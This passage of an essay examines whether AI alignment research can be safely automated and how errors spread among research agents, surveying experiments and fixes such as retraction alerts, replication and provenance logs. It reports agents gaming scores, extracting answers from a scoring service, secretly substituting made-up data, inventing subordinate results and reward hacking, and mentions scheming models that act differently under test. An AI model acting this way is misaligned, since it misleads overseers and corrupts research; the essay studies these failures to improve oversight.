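But companies do learn from models in use, so the premise that alignment has no safe feedback is mostly false for today's models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down what they intend to do or deceive people in obvious ways. Developers can then change the training and see whether the behaviour stops.

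This argument becomes true if a model can do irreversible harm, or if it behaves well whenever it might be under test. What developers learn now will help with such a model only if it fails in ways similar to earlier models. There isn't much evidence on whether it would, and the people most and least worried about automation seem to make different guesses.

This premise mainly affects how bad an undiscovered mistake would be. It also has some effect on how many results come to depend on the mistake, because failure in use is one of the main ways people find mistakes in other fields.

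### Whether checking can keep up

An older post, *Could we automate AI alignment research*, uses Amdahl's law to estimate how much automation could speed up research. If agents do a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the job becomes at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Automating 50% of the work makes the job twice as fast, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast.

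The same formula applies to building and checking separately. Suppose agents can do 95% of the work of producing a study but only half the work of checking one, because people must still judge what it means. Studies would appear twenty times as fast, but checks would still take half as long as before. The building rate times the checking delay, which determined how far errors spread in the toy model, would rise tenfold.

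These percentages are guesses, and building may not speed up so much. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers will need many long runs to study them, and agents can't build on an experiment until it finishes. People also don't have to read everything. They could let the research continue and concentrate on the results that most other work depends on.

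Lermen is more pessimistic in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, a talk from June 2026. He argues that human oversight breaks down as the volume of research grows, and that automation will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. If he is right, alignment researchers will have less time to check their work before companies rely on it.

The comparison with human fields depends more on checking speed than on any other premise. Agents could reuse results at once, miss many errors and make the same mistakes as each other, and still do no worse than people if someone found the mistakes proportionately sooner. Where a task has a clear and reliable test, agents can probably speed up checking about as much as building, and the argument fails. The argument is much stronger for judgements about what the tests show. Correlated errors strengthen it further, because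 they limit how much checking people can safely leave to other agents.

### Carlsmith's conditional optimism

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses many of the same difficulties but is more hopeful. He writes that "we have a real shot" if people can evaluate the research well enough, if they prevent scheming or get good work out of AI systems despite it, and if they put in enough time, money and effort. He thinks that any of these conditions could plausibly fail.

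He reasonably asks only whether AI can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, since a large amount of work of that quality would help with the harder problems. If people could never recognise good alignment research, they couldn't solve the problem without AI either. He does note that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, and we may not have this for an AI agent.

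Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats. Other work resembles biology or physics, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether its interpretation predicts anything new. A third kind, which he calls conceptual, cannot be settled by experiment or formal proof before someone needs an answer. People can only think and argue about it, and they have a much weaker record in such subjects, which include philosophy and forecasting the distant future.

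He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work. Researchers can inspect and alter an AI model far more freely than neuroscientists can inspect and alter a brain, and can run experiments at computer speed. His most important suggestion is to use this automated work to improve how researchers evaluate conceptual research.

For example, agents could test debate as a way to check answers. One AI argues for an answer that researchers know to be true, another argues for a false one, and the researchers see whether an uninformed judge picks correctly. Or someone could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people find the mistakes. Researchers could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can reproduce those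 results with the model's help.

This is the best reply to the claim that checking will fall behind, because it uses faster building to shorten the delay in checking. It works only if methods that succeed on questions with known answers also succeed on questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods will. Breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier, and the methods they reviewed have no satisfactory way to combine the answers when the uncertainties in those answers are correlated.

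Carlsmith accepts that assessing the safety of even a human-level AI researcher is partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that getting that far won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If so, people might be able to do most of the conceptual work themselves. They would still have to notice a flaw like the one in the ten studies, and do so again for each new generation of models.

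## What automated research systems have done with errors so far

Several groups have given AI agents research to do and recorded what went wrong. These experiments test fairly directly whether agents miss errors and whether different agents make the same ones. They provide much less evidence about how far a false result spreads once other agents build on it.

### Two papers their expert readers rejected

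Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose findings the agents couldn't look up. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data fed to a model for tables. The papers' own authors graded the agents' results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

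The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The human authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The second project shows how an early mistake can affect the rest of the work. The agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, after quick tests on limited data. It then argued that no such detector could exist and spent the remaining days supporting that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who marked the paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Suppose one of the six approaches was sound, but its quick test had only a 40% chance of showing this. The agent would then have had a 60% chance of discarding it and basing the final paper on that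 error.

An AI reviewer rated the drafts "weak reject" in each of ten rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human expert later made, but raising them early did little good because the agent added caveats and narrowed its claims instead of starting again.

The agents handled misreported results better. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. The main agent had been told to double-check, and the count excludes any case that both it and the researchers missed. In the detector project, the agent also found a statistical error after a repeat experiment seemed to overturn its conclusion.

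The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But a second attempt at the detector question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

### Choices missing from the finished paper

Kirgis and colleagues could see the detector paper's main weakness by reading it, but *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for faults that a reader can't see. It tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a whole study and write it up. The task was an invented puzzle about rows of coloured shapes, so the models could not have seen it in training.

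In one experiment the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system looked at the test labels, yet The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or made-up data, and its papers didn't always disclose this. Anyone comparing a new method with those scores would be using a result from a different and probably easier test.

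Another experiment examined how each system picks which result to report. The researchers gave each system five candidate studies, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate that did best in training and validation did worst on the test. A system that ignored test scores when choosing would pick the same candidate as before.

| System | Picked the best in training, original scores | Same, test scores reversed | Picked the worst in training, original scores | Same, test scores reversed |
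|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Preferring a candidate with a good test score can be reasonable, but the winner's score then overstates how good it is. If twenty methods guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each should score about 50%, but the best of them will score about 53% on average. If a paper reports only that method, the three extra points will look like a small discovery even though they came from luck.

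Agent Laboratory also took the first four benchmarks on the list in 82% of the runs where it chose any, although the researchers shuffled the list each time. If a pipeline gave every agent the list in the same order, most of the studies would use the same four benchmarks and share any flaws in them.

These systems used older models than Kirgis's agents, which showed no sign of hiding or misrepresenting data, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to newer systems. But choosing a winner by its test score inflates that score no matter which model chooses.

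### Agents that can see their score

Progress on some alignment questions can be measured with a numerical score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored agents on how much of the performance gap they recovered when a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

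The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary. Sometimes they trained a model many times with different random starting points, kept the version that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next model.

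In one trick, agents extracted answers from the scoring service. An agent submitted its predictions, changed one, and resubmitted them. If the score rose, the new answer was right. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of, but with unlimited submissions, anyone could recover all the answers to a 1,000-question test in 1,001 attempts. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

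Wen and colleagues did their main search on conversations, where cheating was harder, and tried two of the resulting methods on mathematics and programming. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. In a third test, they used one of the methods to train a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production software. The improvement was half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they adapted the method badly, so this result isn't strong evidence that the original finding was false.

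Another of the agents' methods recovered 93% of the gap using contrast-consistent search. Wen and colleagues describe this step as finding a "truth direction" inside the model, although Farquhar's critique had shown years earlier that the technique can find other things. The method may still work, because it combines the technique with the weak model's labels and the score measures only the final predictions. But a later agent that accepted the description and built an honesty test on it would inherit the mistake.

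### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues guarded against some of these tricks by having their agents submit a trained model instead of answers, hiding the test questions from them, and requiring them to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. For each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

For the human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct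 comparison of agents with people.

A monitoring program confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the researchers reported. The monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some cheating.

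The agents' choice of methods is good evidence for correlated errors. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. The agents mostly followed the dominant literature, although Jeannot lists freedom from confirmation bias among the advantages of AI in science. But for two of the failures, they switched to another approach when it scored better. A flaw that showed up in the benchmarks might therefore not last long, but a hidden one would affect nearly every method.

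Sharing results seemed to help the agents too. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in one sycophancy run, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with the forum. This is weak evidence because there was only one run of each kind, but if the gain is real, developers have a reason to let agents build on each other's results before anyone has reviewed them.

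### Where a fixed score stops helping

Claude Opus 4.8 did well in Chen's experiments and badly in Kirgis's. The results are hard to compare because the tasks and software differed and conference standards are high. Still, the most obvious difference is that Chen's agents learned within hours whether an idea had worked, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and they settled for weak evidence.

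Success with a fixed score also depends on people choosing a good one. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Using several benchmarks worked better, but they can't detect failures that nobody has thought to measure. In the experiment where Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, against 72% for the released model. That is impressive for 60 hours' work, but the agent had been optimising the audit score, so 65% may overstate the improvement.

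The paper's title claims success only on "well-characterized" failures. The title of the same researchers' blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out that qualification and adds "reliably". Anyone who cites only the blog post's title will be claiming more than the experiments support.

### Retracted papers in a model's memory

An agent can also start from a false result that people published. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. These were among the most publicised retractions, and journals had issued all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models had no internet access.

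OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 identified 16% and DeepSeek R1 identified 12%. Combining their answers would have raised the share only to 22% (36 papers), because all three missed the other 125. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of papers identified by all three would have been about 0.5, but the actual number was 14. Even when a model correctly identified a paper as retracted, the reason it gave was usually wrong.

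When given the full text of papers that no journal had retracted, the models wrongly called one retracted in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers. A model's claim that a paper was retracted is therefore worth checking, but its failure to mention a retraction is almost no assurance that there wasn't one.

The models often replied that the text they had been given didn't mention a retraction, so a different question might have led them to recall more. A model that searches the web could find the retraction notice if it searched for one. Thelwall's test also doesn't measure how often a retracted finding affects a model's answers on other subjects. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, answers confidently without accounting for a later correction, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

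Researchers could test directly how errors spread by planting a false result among the papers or shared findings that agents read, then counting how many later results depend on it. Luo and colleagues planted false labels to catch cheating, but didn't follow the results into further studies. Chen's shared forum would suit such an experiment well because it keeps the code and score for every method.

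### Models trained on the output of models

Errors can also enter through training, without an agent reading any particular paper. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text written by its predecessor, then repeated this for several generations. Rare material disappeared first, and later generations produced increasingly repetitive nonsense. Shumailov's team called this *model collapse*. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in each round greatly reduced the damage.

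Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that the outcome depends heavily on whether new text replaces the old or joins it. In a simple statistical model, if each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is n times the error after one. If the data accumulate, it is

1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

times as large. After ten generations the error is 10 times the original in the first case and only about 1.55 times in the second. However many generations follow, the second figure never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

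However, a later theoretical analysis by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. All this work concerns a gradual loss of accuracy across a whole dataset. A single false finding that many studies rely on could survive even if the data accumulate, because adding new papers doesn't remove the mistake.

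### How well AI reviewers find mistakes

In the two experiments with planted errors described earlier, the best AI checkers found 60–71% of the errors. FLAWS, a benchmark from late 2025, contains about 700 errors that undermine a paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best of five models, located about 39% of these errors, even when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. The results aren't directly comparable, because some planted errors are much easier to spot than others.

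Luo and colleagues measured false alarms as well. They built a balanced set of studies with and without four faults, such as test data leaking into training, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each one. Given only the finished paper, it caught 47% of the faults and wrongly flagged 44% of the sound studies, hardly better than chance. Given the code and a log of the work, it caught 78% and wrongly flagged 30%.

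That is a large improvement, but false alarms would still outnumber correct warnings if faults were uncommon. If 100 of every 1,000 studies contained the fault, the checker, given the code and logs, would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound studies. Only about 22% of its warnings would be right, and someone would have to investigate all 348.

Some models report errors in almost every article. When Thelwall used his three models to check published articles for clear errors of method, Gemma 3 reported them in at least 97% of each journal's articles. He checked some of the claims by hand in 30 articles and found two that seemed plausible. The others he describes were wrong or trivial.

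In Kirgis's study, the agents' own AI reviewer correctly rejected every draft, but it was never given a good paper and might have rejected that too. Another AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports even though the other reviewers disagreed.

### Seven successive versions of one agent

The closest thing to a test over several generations comes from the company Weco AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite the code of another. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, each of which became the starting point for the next.

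They then measured *reward hacking*, in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving what the score is meant to represent. Reward hacking could have built up from version to version, but on a type of programming task that had played no part in the selection, the rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run. The company's human-built agent had a rate of 39%.

The way the system chose rewrites may explain part of this. It graded each version on data that the version couldn't see, so it was less likely to accept a rewrite that only helped an agent exploit its visible score. The human-built agent also wrote all the proposals in this run, so a flaw in a new version couldn't affect how the next one was written. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, each new agent helps assess its successor.

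Srikanth and colleagues measured how the agents behaved but didn't trace any false finding from one version to the next, and neither did the other experiments with research agents described here. These experiments show agents making mistakes, sharing them and sometimes catching them, but none measures how many results come to depend on a mistake over many generations of automated research.

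## Ways to limit the spread of a flawed result

Without measurements of how mistakes spread between agents, nobody can say which precaution an automated pipeline needs most. Judging by the toy model of building and checking, a precaution could bring news of an error to more of the people affected, shorten the time before anyone finds the error, make the damage easier to repair, or reduce how much people build in the meantime. Spreading the news has been tested the most, with mostly discouraging results.

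### Telling people about retractions

Retraction Watch staff compile a database of retractions by hand from PubMed, publishers' websites and other sources. Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, acquired the database in 2023 and made it free to use. The price was $175,000 plus $120,000 a year, rising by 5% annually, for an initial five years (Crossref, 2023). That comes to about $840,000, or $17 for each of the roughly 50,000 retractions the two organisations had on record at the time. Crossref later added the entries to its main data feed, so programs that read the feed can pick them up.

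Reference managers, the programs researchers use to store and insert citations, can use this list to warn them about retracted papers. Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration* explains that the program marks retracted papers in a user's collection and asks for confirmation before the user cites one. If a journal retracts a paper already cited in a draft, Zotero warns the user the next time they update the citations, even if a co-author added the citation. EndNote added similar alerts in 2021, according to infoDOCKET's *EndNote Adds Retraction Watch Notification Integration* (2021).

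The alerts don't catch every retraction promptly. At launch, Zotero's alerts covered only papers with a DOI or PubMed ID, about three quarters of the database. The University of Pittsburgh warns that some retractions enter the database weeks late. wanghongtao (2026), in *Retraction watch dont work in Zotero 8 beta*, reported a retracted paper that triggered no alert, and a Zotero developer replied that the paper was missing from the dataset Crossref supplies. Thelwall's test suggests that asking a chatbot is no substitute for the alerts, and in a study of 21 chatbots described by Retraction Watch, the same prompt produced different answers.

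In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested whether email notices would reduce citations of retracted papers. They randomly divided 15,921 retracted papers into two groups and sent nearly 247,000 emails to authors who had cited papers in one group. Over the next year, both groups gained new citations at almost the same rate. Of the authors who answered a survey question, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions in question.

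These emails went to people who had already cited the paper, although many of its future citations would come from others. An alert that appears while someone is writing may work better. DeVito and colleagues think such alerts may already be having an effect, but their trial didn't measure it.

A second randomised trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, tested whether warnings lead to corrections. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues emailed authors about 86 reviews and guidelines that had cited retracted trials as evidence, and received replies about 44 of them. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, but neither that nor copying in the journal's editor led to more corrections. A year later only nine of the publications had a correction, although the researchers had judged that about half of those they identified would probably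 reach different findings without the retracted trials.

### Marking the reviews themselves

Avenell and colleagues concluded that journals should mark such publications until the authors have dealt with the problem. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, began doing this in 2026. It labels retracted studies in its database of trials and matches them to the reviews that include them. Just under 1% of its 9,500 reviews had a retracted paper in their analyses, according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them in Cochrane reviews* (2026). Cochrane ignores retracted papers that a review mentions only in its introduction or has already excluded, which keeps the list short enough for people to work through.

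Each affected review immediately gets a note for readers while its authors check whether the retracted studies affect its findings. In one of two test cases, a 2016 review of fertility drugs, removing four retracted studies did not change the overall findings. The other, a review of antioxidants and fertility, was handled under the older, slower process. An outside detector flagged it in December 2023, Cochrane added a note a year later, and a fuller note followed in March 2026.

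Removing a retracted study from a review takes longer than posting a note. Cochrane lets authors do this only as part of a full update, because readers would otherwise assume from the new publication date that the review covers the latest research. Cochrane also has no fixed rule for when to retract the review itself. Some people it consulted would retract a review if 15% of its data came from a retracted study, while others would do so only if more than half did.

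The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac built Feet of Clay, a detector that lists papers citing work that has been retracted, is under an expression of concern or was flagged by his other detectors. IRIT's *‘Feet of Clay’ Detector* asks people who confirm a problem to post it on PubPeer, a public site for comments on papers. By February 2026 the detector had found 1.12 million papers, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar* (2026). One was a book chapter on lung cancer that cited 64 studies that were retracted or under an expression of concern. Springer Nature retracted the chapter two months after publication, over its authors' objections.

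A reader of that article rightly objected that retraction should depend on how authors used the cited work, since a paper's conclusions don't depend on most of its citations. Checking 1.12 million papers at ten minutes each would take about a hundred people a year, and they would spend most of that time on papers whose findings are safe. Cochrane looks only for retracted data inside an analysis, which is much more efficient but works only where someone has recorded which studies each analysis used.

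### Finding errors sooner

All these alerts come only after a retraction, which may take years. Some errors are easy to find before publication. For example, programs can look up every reference in a manuscript. The organisers of ICLR 2026 arranged such a check, although people still had to examine about one citation in eighty.

The program statcheck tests whether a paper's reported p-values match its other statistics. For example, if a paper reports t = 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.01, statcheck would flag the p-value, because the first two numbers imply 0.036. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two psychology journals that adopted the program with two similar journals, using more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell steeply in the journals that adopted it, but the journals weren't assigned at random, so something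 else may have contributed. The program can also wrongly flag p-values that authors have properly adjusted for multiple tests, and a paper can pass the check even if the effect it reports doesn't exist.

Harder errors take an expert's time to find, and someone has to pay for it. University of Bern's *ERROR* describes a programme, modelled on software companies' rewards for finding bugs, that pays investigators to examine the data, code and materials of important psychology papers. Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science* quotes a report that investigators receive up to 1,000 francs a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for serious errors, from a budget of 250,000 francs over four years. At the full basic fee and with no bonuses, that budget would cover about 250 papers. The authors must also agree to take part, as The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* notes, so the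 programme is unlikely to catch much fraud.

### Replicating a result before using it

*Internal replication of computational workflows in scientific research* argues that replication by outsiders may come too late to stop people from funding projects or making policy on the basis of an error. A team can catch some errors earlier by repeating its own computations before it publishes. Replicating everything with new data would catch more errors but costs far more.

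Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, simulated a field that runs 100 experiments, of which nine test a real effect. If an experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time, the expected number of positive results is

0.8 × 9 + 0.05 × 91 = 7.2 + 4.55 = 11.75.

About 39% of these results are false. If researchers repeat every study and keep only the results that succeed both times, about 4% of the results they keep are false.

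The simulation compared replicating every positive result before publication with publishing first and replicating only the results that attract interest. Researchers confirmed about the same number of interesting true effects under both policies. Replicating before publication took about 10% more experiments, rising to nearly 40% when a good theory guided the research and to 50% or more when researchers also replicated negative results. Most of the extra work went into findings that nobody wanted to use.

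But the simulation counts only experiments, not the work that people build on a false result before anyone replicates it. Lewandowsky and Oberauer recognise that readers may still believe a published result after a replication fails. They propose that journals publish new findings provisionally, ban citations to them for perhaps a year, and invite others to replicate them. If the replication failed, the original authors would withdraw the paper.

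An automated pipeline could replicate a result with new data the first time an agent asked to build on it, and release the result only if it held up. The pipeline would not need to check results that no agent asked to use. It should also record failed replications where other agents can see them. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (2015) presents a model in which reporting a failed replication usually conveys more information than reporting a successful one, though a single failure is often compatible with a true claim.

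### Records that show what to redo

Identifying the later results that depend on an error takes expert work, as it did for Fu and Schneider's ten chemistry articles. Authors could make this work much easier by recording what supports each claim as they write.

Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2014), in *Micropublications*, designed a format for recording scientific claims and the evidence for them. The simplest micropublication is a statement with its author's name. A fuller one links the statement to the data and methods behind it, to supporting claims in other papers and to any objections. A program could follow these links from a claim in a review to the original experiment, or start from a faulty dataset and list every claim that depends on it. An earlier format, the nanopublication, records a statement and where it came from but not the evidence for it.

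The paper illustrates the format with examples but doesn't test whether it reduces errors. The format's main burden is the time it takes authors. Journals had already tried asking for computer-readable summaries, and Clark's team says those experiments faltered because authors are rewarded for publishing claims and have little reason to formalise them. Micropublications therefore allow ordinary sentences, but someone still has to add the links.

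Agents don't have this problem, because the software that runs them can record what they do automatically. For each result, a pipeline would need to log:

- the exact versions of the code, data, models and evaluation harness, along with any random seeds
- every earlier result or outside paper that the agent used, and what it used it for
- the assumptions that the conclusion needs
- all the attempts, including those the agent discarded

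Suppose result A is a cleaned dataset, B is a measurement made on it, and C and D are conclusions drawn from B. When someone finds a mistake in A, the pipeline corrects it and reruns B. If B comes out the same, C and D can stand, and the repair takes one rerun instead of three. If B changes, the pipeline reruns C and D as well. Human researchers rarely manage this, because the people who produced C may have changed jobs, lost the code or never heard about the mistake in A.

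The second item on the list is the hardest to record well. If an agent reads 200 earlier results before writing its own, a bare list of what it read would make the new result seem to depend on all of them. The agent has to identify which ones its conclusion depends on, and it may get this wrong. A false belief that the model learned in training won't appear in the log. Rerunning the work can't repair a judgement, such as what a set of honesty tests implies, so someone has to make that judgement again.

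### When waiting is worth it

The surest way to limit how much work depends on an error is to stop anyone from using a result until it passes a check, but this delays later work even when the result is right. An example with invented numbers shows how that delay compares with the harm from building on an error.

Each result gains dependents at the rate of 0.5 a month, the faster of the two rates used earlier. One result in ten contains an error that the check will find. Redoing a dependent result takes two weeks of work, and each month of waiting costs the equivalent of one week. If people build straight away and the check takes m months, the expected rework in weeks is

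0.1 × 2 × (e^(0.5m) − 1).

| Length of check | Dependents by the end | Expected rework if people build at once | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.6 | 0.1 weeks | 1 week |
| 4 months | 6.4 | 1.3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 8 months | 54 | 10.7 weeks | 8 weeks |

Waiting loses less time than building on the result right away once the check takes more than about seven months. If a pipeline built ten times as fast, 147 dependent results would accumulate during a one-month check. The expected rework would be about 29 weeks, or 3 weeks if automatic reruns cut the work by nine tenths. Both are more than the one week lost by waiting. Waiting for a weak check does little good, because the errors it misses will spread anyway.

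The example also assumes that people can redo whatever they built. A company can't always undo the release of a dangerous model. It could let agents keep experimenting with unchecked results but refuse to base a release on any of them until the checks are complete. This would delay relatively few decisions and cover the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Checks for automated alignment research

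In alignment research, the checkers may make the same errors as the agents whose work they check. Suppose one checker misses 30 errors out of 100. A second checker that is equally good but makes unrelated mistakes would miss only nine of those 30, while a near copy of the first might miss 25. The experiments with planted errors suggest that using models from different companies helps, but more accurate models tend to share mistakes. Varying the method as well probably helps more, for example by having one checker read the paper, another rerun the code and a third collect new data.

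Bowkis and colleagues suggest handling shared assumptions with a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram used in safety engineering that links each piece of evidence to the assumptions behind it and gives each assumption a probability. The earlier example of ten favourable studies shows how this could help. When all ten shared one assumption with a 10% chance of being badly wrong, they favoured safety by only 2 to 1. If the studies were split evenly between two independent assumptions of this kind, the odds would rise to about 13 to 1, and with five such assumptions, to about 160 to 1. A company could therefore learn much more from the same number of studies by spreading them over different assumptions.

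The network includes only the assumptions that somebody has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the links between studies can also change suddenly. For instance, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

They also propose condensing a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check, which they call a *compactification*. One agent would write the new studies. A second agent would see only these and try to predict the original research's conclusions, and the first agent's score would depend on how well the second predicts them. Developers could then train agents to raise this score. Picking the most important existing papers would be simpler, but people would have to trust the agent's choice.

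The score measures whether the summary matches the full research, which may itself be wrong. If 200 studies used the same flawed honesty test, the best summary would let a reader predict all 200 wrong conclusions. The summary could still help people find the flaw, because they might have time to question the honesty test in five studies but not in 200. One copy of a model might also predict the conclusions correctly from another copy's summary even when people find that summary obscure, so it would make sense to test whether human readers can predict them too.

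Bowkis and colleagues present these as ideas for future research and have not tested them. They also suggest a way to measure how well different kinds of review work. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team, with help from agents, would try to find them. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it could count the ones the second team missed.
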